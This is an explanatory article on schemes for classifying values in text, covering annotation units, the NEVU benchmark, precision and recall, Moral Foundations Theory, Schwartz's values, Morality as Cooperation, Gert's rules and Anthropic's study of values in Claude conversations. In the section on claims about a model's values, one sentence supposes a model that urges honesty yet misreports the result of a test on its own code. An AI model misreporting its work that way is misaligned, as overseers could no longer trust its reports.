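# Schemes for classifying the values expressed in human-written and AI-generated text

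## What does it mean to classify the values in a text?

Value classification sorts texts, or parts of texts, by the values they express. A value here is a consideration that someone treats as making a thing good, right or worth pursuing, such as honesty, security or care for the weak. Political scientists use value classification to find out what parties appeal to in their manifestos, and AI researchers use it to compare language models' replies with each other and with human writing. The result is usually a set of percentages, such as the percentage of replies in which a model appeals to fairness.

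A scheme is a list of categories with definitions and rules for applying them. The codebook is the written version that people work from, with examples and exclusions. The annotator is the person or, often now, the language model that applies it.

### Labelling one piece of advice

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should lend his brother money, and receives this answer:

> Tell your brother this week that you can't lend him the money. He deserves a straight answer, and your savings have to cover the rent. It is your money and your decision. You could offer to go through his bills with him. The town hall runs a free debt clinic on Thursdays.

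Suppose an annotator has a toy scheme of four values: honesty, security, care and fairness. Before labelling starts, someone has to choose the unit of text. The reply as a whole expresses honesty, security and care. But its opening sentence is a bare instruction, and only the next sentence reveals that the point is honesty, so an annotator who reads each sentence alone leaves the opening blank. Researchers use very different units. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses 74,231 separate sentences from news articles and political manifestos. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) uses five-sentence passages from German sources and marks the individual phrases that express a value.

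A codebook also has to settle how much an annotator may infer. "Your savings have to cover the rent" could be a remark about a budget or an appeal to security. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition for value classifiers, gave annotators the loose instruction to find the values that each sentence refers to. Becker and colleagues were stricter. They looked for arguments that use a moral value to press a demand, and accepted a passage only if it contained a value, a demand (stated or implied) and a link between the two. The rent sentence passes that test because it gives the reason for refusing the loan. Even with good instructions, two careful readers may disagree. In an example from *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), one reader finds universalism in an argument for a multi-party system, and another finds achievement and personal security.

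"It is your money and your decision" appeals to a value, personal autonomy, that has no category in the toy scheme. Psychologists have produced several ready-made lists, including Moral Foundations Theory, Schwartz's basic values and Morality as Cooperation, but each has gaps too. The annotator can put the sentence in the nearest category, label it "other" if the codebook allows that, or assign nothing. If the annotator assigns nothing, the sentence looks the same as the one about the debt clinic, which expresses no value. About half of the sentences in Yeste and Rosso's corpus carry none of its nineteen values, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of them express no value and how many express one missing from the list.

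The sentence about the straight answer expresses both honesty and security, so an annotator limited to one label per sentence would have to leave one out. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 16 labelled datasets, distinguishes multi-label classification, in which a text may receive no label, one or several, from multiclass classification, in which it receives exactly one. It uses multi-label classification because values tend to occur together.

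The last step is to add up the labels. If the annotator leaves the opening sentence unlabeled, honesty, security and care each appear in one of the five sentences, or 20 percent, and each makes up a third of the labels. If the annotator reads the opening sentence in context and labels it as honesty, honesty rises to 40 percent of sentences and half of all labels. If replies are counted instead of sentences, this difference disappears, because the reply expresses honesty either way. None of these totals is wrong, but a share of sentences from one paper is not comparable with a share of replies from another.

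### Four ways a value can appear in a sentence

A value can turn up in a sentence without the writer standing behind it. Honesty will do as the example:

- Mentioning the value: "The questionnaire has six items about honesty."
- Endorsing it: "Tell her the truth, because she has a right to know."
- Reporting someone else's endorsement: "The bishop told the congregation that honesty comes before loyalty."
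- Describing its violation: "The minister hid the figures from parliament for a year."

A search for the word "honesty" finds the sentences about the questionnaire and the bishop but misses the only sentence in which the writer urges anyone to be honest.

An expressed value is a value stated or implied in a text, whatever the author believes or does. The bishop's sentence therefore expresses honesty, though the value is the bishop's, while the questionnaire sentence expresses no value because nobody in it treats honesty as a reason for anything. Becker and colleagues collected 11,503 passages by searching for about 3,000 words that tend to signal morality, then checked which passages used a value to argue for something. Only 18 percent did in the training and development portions. That figure is probably too low, because the test portion reached 45 percent largely after three experts rechecked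 passages first set aside as neutral and recovered 278 more. Neutral passages were still the majority in every portion. For example, the paper counts a passage about a mayor who stays silent about child poverty while promoting prestige projects as moral argument, but not a passage about researchers collecting data on child poverty.

Language models have trouble with this distinction. Becker and colleagues tested models on 150 passages from the same corpus. The models identified moral argument in 59 percent of them, while expert annotators identified it in 38 percent. One main cause of the false positives was that several models responded to words such as "duty" or "wrong" even when the passage was descriptive or the word was quoted.

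Designers of a scheme must also decide how to label violations of a value. Moral Foundations Theory pairs each value with its violation, such as care with harm, and in the German passages harm (22 percent) was more common than care (16 percent). Touché's competition had a separate task in which classifiers judged whether a sentence shows a value as attained or constrained. Yeste and Rosso used the competition's English data but merged the two directions into one label per value. That is reasonable for testing whether a classifier can find a value at all, but it gives a sentence about a cleaned-up river the same label as one about a poisoned river. A high count for nature in such data may therefore reflect praise, alarm or both.

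### Whose value is it?

News reports make the problem of ownership hard to avoid, because a reporter who endorses nothing still describes people who pursue values and people who trample on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, built a benchmark called NEVU around this point. They took 2,865 English news articles and broke each into small events, then grouped the events into longer chains and story episodes. For each article they also listed the main actors. A label in NEVU never attaches to a stretch of text alone. It attaches to a pair, a unit of text *u* and an actor *a*, and each pair has two sets of values:

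*Y*⁺(*u*, *a*) = the values with which the actor's conduct or situation in that unit is aligned

*Y*⁻(*u*, *a*) = the values that it contradicts

One article in the benchmark covers a knife attack at the Paris police headquarters. The labels mark the attacker as contradicting values such as "have a safe country" and "have good health", and officials and police as aligned with values such as "be responsible" and "be courageous". Without the actors, the article would carry all of these values, and no one could tell from the labels who had defended safety and who had attacked it.

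Direction also matters when counting values. Of the 168,061 value labels in the benchmark, 39,281 (a little under a quarter) are contradictory, meaning that the actor violated the value. A plain count of which values appear in the news would still add these labels to the violated values' totals.

A smaller example in the paper shows how the mistake happens. A woman called Teresa recalls that she became a second mother to her family because her own mother drank and her father did nothing about it. The correct label marks "be responsible" as contradictory for the father. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, instead marked "be responsible", "be loving" and "be helpful" as aligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model associated the word "father" with a stereotype of the good parent, which is plausible, though one example cannot establish it. A version of the same model with extra training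 on the benchmark gave only the correct label. An annotator might well mark the same value as aligned for Teresa, because she took on the work that her father refused.

The benchmark's labels deserve some caution. Humans made the final decision on only about 9 percent of them. Agreement among three language models settled 46 percent, and a further round of checking by three models settled the rest. When five student annotators audited a sample of 285 cases, the value labels scored 83 percent on the strict measure. The labels are good enough to support the argument for recording actors, but they are a weaker standard for ranking models with similar scores.

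### Verdicts, sentiment and topic

Philosophers distinguish descriptive ethics, which records the values people follow, from normative ethics, which concerns what is right. Value classification is descriptive. In one scenario from Chen and colleagues' collection, a doctor can save a patient only by cutting off part of the patient's body, and does so against the patient's wishes. Human annotators and the model both marked the rule "do not cause pain" as relevant. This label records that the operation conflicts with the rule, but not whether the doctor should have operated. Becker and colleagues likewise trained their annotators to attend to the language of a passage and to set aside whether they agreed with it.

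Researchers have not always kept describing people's moral views separate from making moral judgments. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in computational language research and found that 61 did not define the moral terms they used. Some researchers called their work descriptive but then used their models to judge new situations, treating a record of what people approve of as a judgment about what they ought to do. The survey ends in January 2023 and practice may have improved since, but the two are easy to confuse because the word "moral" is used for both.

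Classifying a text by sentiment (whether its tone is positive or negative) or by topic does not identify the values it expresses. A letter-writer in Becker and colleagues' corpus expresses care in a hostile tone, calling it "outrageous" how politicians ignore the needs of children. Texts on the same topic can also express different values. "We need to do more to protect the environment", a codebook example that Yeste and Rosso reproduce, expresses concern for nature, while a sentence such as "Environmental rules have cost this town four hundred jobs" appeals to economic security.

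### Measuring how well the labels fit

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with reference labels, usually from human annotators. The invented counts below are for 1,000 texts.

| Value | Texts with the value (reference) | Texts the classifier labelled | Labelled correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 400 | 500 | 360 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
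| Humility | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, for care 360 out of 500. Recall is the share of the real cases that the classifier caught, 360 out of 400. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier therefore cannot get a high F1 by assigning a value to every text (perfect recall, poor precision) or by labelling only the two or three obvious cases. Plain accuracy would be a bad guide here, because a classifier that never assigned humility would still label about 98 percent of the texts correctly.

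Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, which in this table is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.57. Micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled counts of all categories, and here it is 0.74 because most of the cases are care. A micro-F1 well above the macro-F1 suggests that a classifier does worse on rare values. For example, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested reached a micro-F1 of 55 percent and a macro-F1 of 44 percent over 54 values.

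Most readers want to know a label's prevalence, which is the share of texts that carry it. The classifier assigns care to 50 percent of texts, compared with 40 percent in the reference labels, even though its F1 for care is respectable. A respectable F1 therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prevalence. The classifier assigns humility to 1 percent of texts, compared with 2 percent in the reference labels. For fairness, it matches the reference prevalence of 10 percent, but half of its fairness labels are on the wrong texts, so an accurate prevalence doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

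Current classifiers perform poorly on rare values. In Yeste and Rosso's corpus, the common value of societal security appears in 8 to 9 percent of sentences and humility in under 3 percent. Their best system reached a macro-F1 of 0.332, compared with an F1 of about 0.73 on the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence expresses any value. Classifiers of this kind give each value a probability and by convention assign the label when it exceeds 0.5. A good part of the improvement came from lowering that threshold to around 0.3, which raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315 without retraining. A lower threshold also makes the classifier assign more labels, so the reported prevalence of a value depends partly on the threshold chosen.

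All of these scores measure agreement with the reference labels, which can themselves be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 in the NEVU benchmark among models without extra training. But it was also one of the three models whose agreement had settled nearly half of the labels, which may have raised its score.

### Three claims about a model's values

When the writer is a language model, people tend to move from one claim to another that needs much more evidence. Anyone can check the first claim, for example that the chatbot's advice about the loan expresses honesty, against the words of the reply and a codebook.

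"The model often expresses honesty" is a claim about prevalence. Supporting it requires many replies to many kinds of question, a classifier with known errors, and a standard for "often", such as the rate in human advice on the same questions. The choice of questions matters because replies about how to break bad news will contain more talk of honesty than replies about how to invest, and a summary of a bishop's sermon will contain the bishop's values.

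The claim that a model holds honesty as a value is about what guides the model's behaviour, including when nobody has asked it for advice. A model could urge honesty in many replies about family and money and still misreport the result of a test it had run on its own code.

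## Which categories do the established theories of morality and values supply?

The toy scheme for the loan advice had no category for "It is your money and your decision" because its designer hadn't thought of autonomy. Researchers who want a list that depends less on what they happen to think of usually borrow one from psychology or philosophy. Chen and colleagues organised their datasets around four theories that researchers often use to study text: Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), Schwartz's basic values, Morality as Cooperation (MAC) and Gert's common morality.

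These lists were made for different purposes. MFT is an account of the intuitions behind people's sense of right and wrong, MAC is a theory of what morality is for, and Gert's rules set out a code that he thought everyone already shares. Schwartz studied what motivates people, which is a wider subject than morality, so his list includes ambition and pleasure as well as kindness. An annotator using Schwartz's list would be correct to label "Take the promotion, you'd be the youngest manager they've ever had" as achievement, and one using MFT or MAC would be equally correct to say it expresses no value.

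### Moral Foundations Theory

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, thought morality was fundamentally one thing, justice, and that children everywhere move towards it as they practise taking other people's perspectives. Carol Gilligan objected that caring for people is a separate concern that nobody can derive from justice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who did research in Bhubaneswar, India, thought psychologists in Kohlberg's tradition had mainly studied the morality of secular Western societies. He proposed that people around the world use three kinds of moral argument, based on autonomy (harm, rights and justice), community (duty, respect and loyalty) and divinity (purity and sin).

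Jonathan Haidt, who had worked with Shweder, and Craig Joseph published the first version of their list of moral concerns in *Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004). According to *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), they looked for concerns that anthropologists had reported in moral codes around the world and that evolutionary biologists could already explain. They compared these concerns to tastes, since cuisines differ enormously but every cook has to please tongues with the same five receptors.

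| Foundation | Problem that human ancestors faced | What the category covers | A sentence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting children who depend on adults for years | Suffering, need, kindness, cruelty | "Take her some soup, she hasn't eaten since Tuesday." |
| Fairness/cheating | Getting the benefits of two-way partnerships | Justice, trustworthiness, cheating | "He did half the work, so he should get half the fee." |
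| Loyalty/betrayal | Holding a coalition together | Devotion to a team or nation, treachery | "You don't sell your own club's tactics to its rivals." |
| Authority/subversion | Getting on with people above and below in a hierarchy | Obedience, deference, respect for institutions | "She's the judge, so address her properly." |
| Sanctity/degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Purity, piety, temperance, disgust | "Nobody should leave rubbish on a grave." |

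The problem in the second column explains a foundation's origin but does not limit what the category covers. Graham and colleagues distinguish a foundation's original triggers from its current ones. Signs of distress in one's own child originally triggered the care foundation, and baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. A vending machine that keeps the money can trigger the intuition about cheating. Older papers use "ingroup" for loyalty and "purity" for sanctity.

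MFT makes four claims, and Graham and colleagues accept that the theory would fail if any of them were false. One is that the foundations are innate, by which they mean "organized in advance of experience". Their example is an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. Monkeys that watched a video of an adult reacting fearfully to a plastic snake learned to fear it after a single viewing, but those that watched an adult react the same way to plastic flowers did not learn to fear the flowers. Graham and colleagues suspect that moral learning works like this, so that children easily learn to seek revenge but learn to love their enemies only with great difficulty.

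The theory also claims that culture revises this first draft. A girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders and guests every day develops a feel for rank that a girl in a secular American household may never acquire. The theory further holds that moral judgments mostly arrive as quick intuitions, which people then use reasoning to defend to others, and that there are several foundations because there were several problems to solve. If the claim about intuition is right, it complicates the classification of texts, because the reasons in a written argument often defend a judgment the writer had already reached, and an annotator can read only those reasons.

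### Adding liberty and dividing fairness

Haidt's group never presented the five foundations as a complete list. In 2007 they offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could establish another foundation or show that two should be merged or one dropped. According to Graham and colleagues, nobody won the full sum, but three entries earned half of it. John Jost proposed liberty, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed a concern about waste, and Polly Wiessner proposed ownership.

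Haidt suggested liberty/oppression as a sixth foundation in 2012. It centres on anger at bullies and people who dominate others, as in "No landlord should get to decide who visits you." This is close to valuing free choice but not the same. Chen and colleagues' collection includes the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships." Their model labelled it as liberty but the human annotators did not, perhaps because they were looking for an oppressor and the sentence doesn't have one.

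Fairness has changed more. In 2013 Graham and colleagues argued against a separate equality foundation. They thought that fairness requires equal shares in the special case where everyone has contributed equally, and that anger about political inequality might belong with liberty. Ravi Iyer, a co-author, had already pointed out that their fairness questions mostly measured equality, and that people often want equality because they care about others.

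Later surveys favoured a division. In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) surveyed two random halves of a national sample of American adults, with 1,499 people in each, and found that proportionality and equity were distinct from the original foundations. Graham and colleagues use "equity" differently, to mean rewards in proportion to contribution, which Skurka and colleagues call proportionality. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations for a new questionnaire with six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They had written questions for all six before collecting any answers, so they were testing a division they already had in mind.

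Separating equality from proportionality matters because the two can recommend opposite things. "Split the bonus evenly, whoever sold the most" appeals to equality, and "She made most of the sales, so most of the bonus is hers" appeals to proportionality. The older scheme gives both sentences the same label, so a single fairness count could hide a disagreement in political texts. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that people on the left put special weight on equality, while proportionality appeals to both left and right. In a given paper, "six foundations" may mean the original five plus liberty, or the 2023 list, which doesn't include liberty.

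### Is the list contrived?

The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland published the best-known criticism of MFT in 2011. They doubted that the foundations are innate, and argued that a theory of innate morality is hand-waving without support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) notes that they also called the choice of categories "contrived".

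Graham and colleagues accept the test from developmental psychology but reject the demand for genes or brain circuits. They wrote that no known set of genes explained even 5 percent of the variation in people's height, so nobody should expect to find the genes for loyalty. Geneticists have since explained far more of the variation in height, which weakens the comparison. The argument still has some force, because psychologists accept other innate abilities, such as infants' early grasp of physical objects, without knowing the genes involved.

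Their own evidence for innateness is uneven, though. They set five criteria for a foundation:

- People apply it when they judge others whose conduct doesn't affect them.
- Violations provoke a quick emotional reaction.
- It appears in most cultures.
- Infants or other primates show signs of it.
- Biologists have a worked-out account of how it helped individuals to survive or reproduce.

Fairness does well on most of these criteria. Infants react to unfair treatment of third parties, and nobody had found a society in which reciprocity doesn't matter, although the evidence from other primates is disputed. Graham and colleagues knew of precursors of authority in other primates but had no evidence of it from infants, and they had neither kind of evidence for sanctity.

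Graham and colleagues concede more to the charge that the list is contrived. Critics had complained that Haidt and Joseph simply chose five categories after reading five books and articles, and the criteria came nine years after the list. Graham and colleagues compare their task to counting planets, where astronomers have to decide which of the many objects orbiting the sun are important enough for the name. That is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it means that the number five reflects a judgment about usefulness. Suhler and Churchland suggested industry and modesty as further candidates, and Iyer wondered whether loyalty and authority were one foundation.

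Doubts about innateness matter much less for classifying texts than doubts about the list of categories. An annotator can recognise an appeal to loyalty whether or not loyalty is innate. But if the list has no category for hard work, the annotator has the same problem with praise for it as with the appeal to autonomy in the loan advice.

Other critics think that five foundations are too many. Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that every moral judgment is based on perceiving that someone has intentionally harmed a victim. Sam Harris similarly argues that desecrating a Qur'an offends believers because they expect it to lead to harm, in this world or the next. Graham and colleagues reply that this stretches "harm" to cover anything people disapprove of. They cite an experiment by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe in which intent affected people's judgments of assault much more than their judgments of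 incest. This is decent evidence that people judge the two differently, but an annotator could still label a sentence about a burned holy book as either care/harm or sanctity/degradation unless the codebook specifies which to use.

### Schwartz's circle of motivations

Psychologists had lists of values before any of these theories of morality. In 1973 Milton Rokeach defined values, in Yeste and Rosso's summary, as enduring beliefs about desirable ways of behaving or desirable end-states. He drew up a list of 18 end-states, such as freedom, family security and a world at peace, and another of 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious and obedient, and asked people to rank them. But he had no theory of how the 36 values relate to each other, so he couldn't explain why people who prize freedom so often play down obedience.

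In 1992, Shalom Schwartz proposed a theory that treats values as goals that guide a person's life. He argued that these goals must serve the needs of individuals, the demands of dealing with other people, and the survival of groups, and from these he derived ten broad values. He then asked people in twenty countries to rate a long list of specific values, and mapped which ratings rose and fell together. In 2012, he and his colleagues divided the map into nineteen narrower values.

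| Value | Goal | A sentence that fits | Parts in the list of nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | "Work out your own view before you ask for anyone else's." | Thought, action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | "Go, you've never seen the Arctic." | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | "Have the cake, you'll enjoy it." | Undivided |
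| Achievement | Success that others recognise | "Enter the competition, because you could win it." | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control of people or resources | "Ask for the budget, and then they'll have to listen to you." | Dominance, resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | "Keep three months' rent in the bank." | Personal, societal |
| Conformity | Holding back whatever would upset people or break rules | "Don't make a scene at the wedding." | Rules, interpersonal |
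| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | "Our family has always fasted on this day." | Undivided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | "Ring your mother, she worries." | Caring, dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | "People fleeing a war need shelter, wherever they come from." | Concern, nature, tolerance |

The parts add up to seventeen. The other two are humility and face, which means protecting one's public image.

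The rows follow the order of the circle, so the last value is next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who pursues achievement will often gain power as well. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, a man who leaves a steady job to sail round the world gives up security for stimulation.

Schwartz also grouped the ten values into four higher-order categories, which form two opposing pairs. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposed to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposed to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement.

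Because the circle is continuous, the borders between values are partly a matter of convenience, and Schwartz could move from ten values to nineteen without giving up the theory. But changing the list causes problems for anyone who counts labels. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) had to convert the output of a classifier with the newer, finer categories back to the original ten for *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* They dropped humility and face, which had no equivalent among the ten.

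Van der Meer and colleagues chose Schwartz over MFT because they had to compare people's overall value profiles to find out whether people who disagree online have different values. Schwartz's ten values give a more detailed profile than MFT's five foundations. His circle also gives a measure of distance, which they said MFT lacks because it specifies no relations among its foundations. With five unrelated categories, every difference would count the same. In one of their comparisons, the circle places a person who stresses achievement closer to someone who stresses power than to someone who stresses universalism.

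These are good reasons for that purpose, though the contrast is a little too sharp. Graham and colleagues sometimes group loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which gives MFT a loose structure. Van der Meer and colleagues also didn't run the same comparison with MFT, so their study can't show that Schwartz's values explain disagreement better than MFT does. In most of their 100 tests on estimated profiles, the evidence favoured no difference in similarity between pairs of users who disagreed and pairs who agreed.

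### From questionnaires to sentences

Schwartz's values and the moral foundations both owe much of their standing to questionnaires. Graham and colleagues say that most of the findings they review come from one, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A questionnaire describes a concern in plain terms, covers it in several questions, and is answered by the person whose values are being studied. Categories that work well under those conditions may work badly when an annotator has only one sentence from a budget speech.

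The circle describes how priorities go together across many people, but it doesn't limit which values a single sentence can appeal to. "Take the steady job, and every summer you'll be free to go somewhere new" appeals to both security and stimulation, which are in tension on the circle. An annotator who treated opposite values as mutually exclusive would wrongly label only one of them.

Yeste and Rosso give practical reasons for caution. Official language often implies a value without naming it, and neighbouring values are hard to separate. A sentence about feeding hungry children could express benevolence or universalism, depending on whose children they are. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is an argument for banning homeschooling on the grounds that it denies children life skills and the company of their peers. The human annotators labelled it as tradition, though it isn't obvious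 what custom or religion it defends, and the model did not assign that label.

Even with people, the form of the question can change the answer. Graham and colleagues describe research on people with psychopathic traits, who expressed less concern than others about care and fairness on the standard questionnaire, but more about loyalty. When asked instead how much money it would take to make them violate each foundation, they were more willing than others to violate all five, including loyalty.

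There is some evidence that Schwartz's circle of values also appears in text, at least when researchers aggregate a lot of it. Van der Meer and colleagues classified 11.4 million Reddit comments from about 19,000 users and examined which values went together in users' profiles. Achievement and power came out close to each other, as the theory predicts, but a classifier that confuses the two would produce the same pattern. They found the users in five forums, on Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter and the two main American parties, but also collected their comments from many other parts of Reddit. It seems odd that stimulation was one of the two most common values in all five groups of users. These users may value excitement, but it seems at least as likely that the classifier picked up something else, such as a lively tone. Researchers could only find out by checking individual comments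 against Schwartz's definition of stimulation.

The questionnaires are good evidence that these categories describe differences between people. Researchers still have to test, separately for each kind of text, whether annotators can find the same categories in sentences.

### Morality as Cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry started from the single principle that morality is a set of solutions to the recurring problems people face when they could all do better by cooperating. He took these problems from game theory and evolutionary biology, and each kind yields one or more domains of morality. Relatives need help, groups need to coordinate, and people who trade favours need to trust each other. Disputes over resources yield the last four domains in the table, because a dispute can end when one side shows its strength, one side gives way, the two divide the resource, or both respect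 whoever had it first.

| Domain | Problem | A sentence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping relatives | "She's your sister, so of course you take her in." |
| Group | Coordinating for everyone's benefit | "If we all bail, we'll get the boat home." |
| Reciprocity | Trading favours over time | "They fed us last winter, so we'll mend their roof." |
| Heroism | Settling a conflict by showing strength or courage | "He stood up to the raiders, and the village honours him for it." |
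| Deference | Settling a conflict by giving way | "Let the elders choose their places before you sit down." |
| Fairness | Dividing something that several people want | "One of you cuts the cake and the other chooses." |
| Property | Respecting prior possession | "It's his boat, so ask before you take it." |

Some of these names also appear in MFT but cover different things. Fairness in MFT grew out of exchange, including the habit of returning good for good and bad for bad. Curry classifies that habit as reciprocity and limits fairness to how things are divided, so the sentence about the roof would count as fairness in MFT but not in MAC. Property is a full domain in MAC but was still a candidate in MFT in 2013. MAC has no counterpart to sanctity, and no general category like MFT's care foundation, which extends to strangers and baby seals.

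Because MAC derives its seven domains from one principle, it is less open than MFT to the charge that its author picked a list he liked. But that principle also makes its idea of morality narrower. Many people object to cruelty to animals, or to disrespect for the dead, when no cooperation is at stake. Curry must either treat these concerns as non-moral or find a hidden link to cooperation, and the second option is open to the complaint about stretching that Graham and colleagues made against the harm theorists.

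The everyday meanings of the names can also mislead annotators. In Chen and colleagues' collection, experts sorted 2,436 passages from an archive of ethnographies. The experts and the model both chose "group" for a passage about the Dogon people of West Africa, who put harmony within the village above individual differences. Only the model chose "family" for a passage reporting that adultery was rare among the people of Lapland, who kept their marriages sacred. Curry's family domain is about helping kin, so a passage about faithful spouses doesn't clearly belong there, even though the label seems natural in ordinary English.

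### Gert's ten rules

The philosopher Bernard Gert divided morality into rules. He thought that people who disagree about abortion or war still share a common morality whose purpose is to prevent harm. Half of his rules forbid causing a harm that any rational person would want to avoid, and the others forbid conduct that tends to lead to such harms.

- Do not kill: "No strip of land is worth a man's life."
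- Do not cause pain: "You're hurting him, so let go."
- Do not disable: "The dust is ruining the workers' lungs, so shut the plant."
- Do not deprive of freedom: "You can't lock her in because she came home late."
- Do not deprive of pleasure: "Leave them their music, they love it."
- Do not deceive: "Tell the buyer about the damp, or he'll think the house is dry."
- Keep your promises: "You said you'd come, so come."
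- Do not cheat: "Everyone else is sitting the exam without notes, so put yours away."
- Obey the law: "The limit is thirty here, however empty the road is."
- Do your duty: "You're the lifeguard, so you stay until the beach closes."

Gert allows exceptions to the rules. He considers breaking a rule justified if an impartial, rational person could accept a public policy of letting everyone break it in the same circumstances. Annotators do not apply this test.

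Schwartz and Gert both include pleasure, but Schwartz's hedonism is the pursuit of one's own pleasure, while Gert's rule protects other people's. His rules also barely cover doing good. He regarded generosity and rescue as moral ideals, which the rules don't require but people may deserve praise for following. A scheme built on the rules alone will therefore tend to miss encouragement and concentrate on wrongdoing.

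"Duty" in Gert's list means what a person's job or role requires, which is narrower than the everyday sense. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, someone promises to look after a grandfather's dog, turns out to be allergic, and finds the dog a new home. Human annotators marked "do your duty" as relevant, and the model did not. Gert's rule about promises fits the case better, so the model's answer is arguably closer to Gert than the human label is, though it would have counted as an error.

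### What the schemes leave out

Honesty, autonomy and accuracy make useful tests, because each can plainly be a reason for doing something.

Honesty is not among the six foundations in the 2023 MFT questionnaire, although Graham and colleagues were considering it as a foundation in 2013. When they looked at what people said they felt guilty about, lapses of honesty came up more often than any other kind. Deception is among the original triggers of the fairness foundation, so an annotator could label a sentence about a dishonest car dealer as fairness. "Tell her the truth, even though it will hurt" is harder to place, because nobody is trying to take advantage of anyone. Schwartz's survey included honesty as one of several marks of benevolence, so honesty labels are counted in a broader total there too. Only Gert's rules and Rokeach's list have a separate entry for honesty.

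Autonomy fits most clearly under Schwartz's category of self-direction. Moral foundations theory drew on Shweder's work, which included an "ethic of autonomy", but most of what that ethic covered went into care and fairness. The rest was the idea that a choice may be someone's own to make, which has no category among the theory's original five foundations.

None of the schemes has a category for accuracy. "Check the dose again before you write it down" might fit under care or security, because a wrong dose could hurt someone, but "Check the date of the battle again" fits neither. Gert's rule against deception covers lying but not careless, sincere mistakes. These theorists were writing about how people live and treat each other, so they had no particular reason to list accuracy as a value. Its absence is a problem for a researcher who wants to classify encyclopaedia articles or answers to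 factual questions.

| Scheme | Honesty | Autonomy | Accuracy | Some other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT, original five | Partly under fairness | None; the proposed liberty foundation covers part of it | None | Achievement, pleasure, property |
| MFT, 2023 questionnaire | No category of its own | None | None | Achievement, pleasure, property, liberty |
| Schwartz, ten or nineteen | Within benevolence | Self-direction | None | Reward in proportion to contribution |
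| MAC | Partly under reciprocity | None | None | Achievement, pleasure, sanctity, care for strangers and animals |
| Gert's rules | "Do not deceive" | "Do not deprive of freedom" | None, unless a role makes it a duty | Achievement, sanctity, generosity |
| Rokeach's 36 values | "Honest" | "Freedom" and "independent" | None; "logical" comes nearest | Loyalty, tradition, care for nature |

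## How are new schemes built for AI systems?

A researcher who needs a category for accuracy can add one to an existing list of values. Researchers can also start without a list, extract value terms from the texts and then group them, which produces an inductive taxonomy. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built the first large inductive taxonomy for AI-generated text, using conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude models.

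They define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model responds. They judge this from what the model writes and make no claim about its inner workings, so their "AI values" are expressed values.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations held between 18 and 25 February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Of these, 91 percent were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, only Claude models read the conversations. The researchers saw only totals and dropped any value that appeared in one or a few conversations.

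A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first rated how subjective each conversation was on a four-level scale. "What's the capital of France?" is level 1, a question about the symptoms of diabetes is level 2, a plan for two weeks in Italy is level 3, and "Should I become a vegetarian?" is level 4. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 percent of the total. This is a sensible way to find conversations that involve a choice between values, but it also removes most factual questions, where accuracy matters most. The study's figure for accuracy therefore mainly describes advice, planning and creative work.

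Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and named the values in Claude's replies in one to four words each, without a list to choose from. The researchers told it to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values, promoted a value through its own choices, raised a consideration the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request. It named 3,307 different values overall, with an average of 4.0 per conversation, and found none in only 1.4 percent of conversations. The researchers also extracted users' values under a stricter rule.

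Two published worked examples come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user wants proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The chatbot answers that scholars disagree and advises the user to consult one. The extracted values are epistemic humility (admitting the limits of one's knowledge), religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The words that support each value are easy to find.

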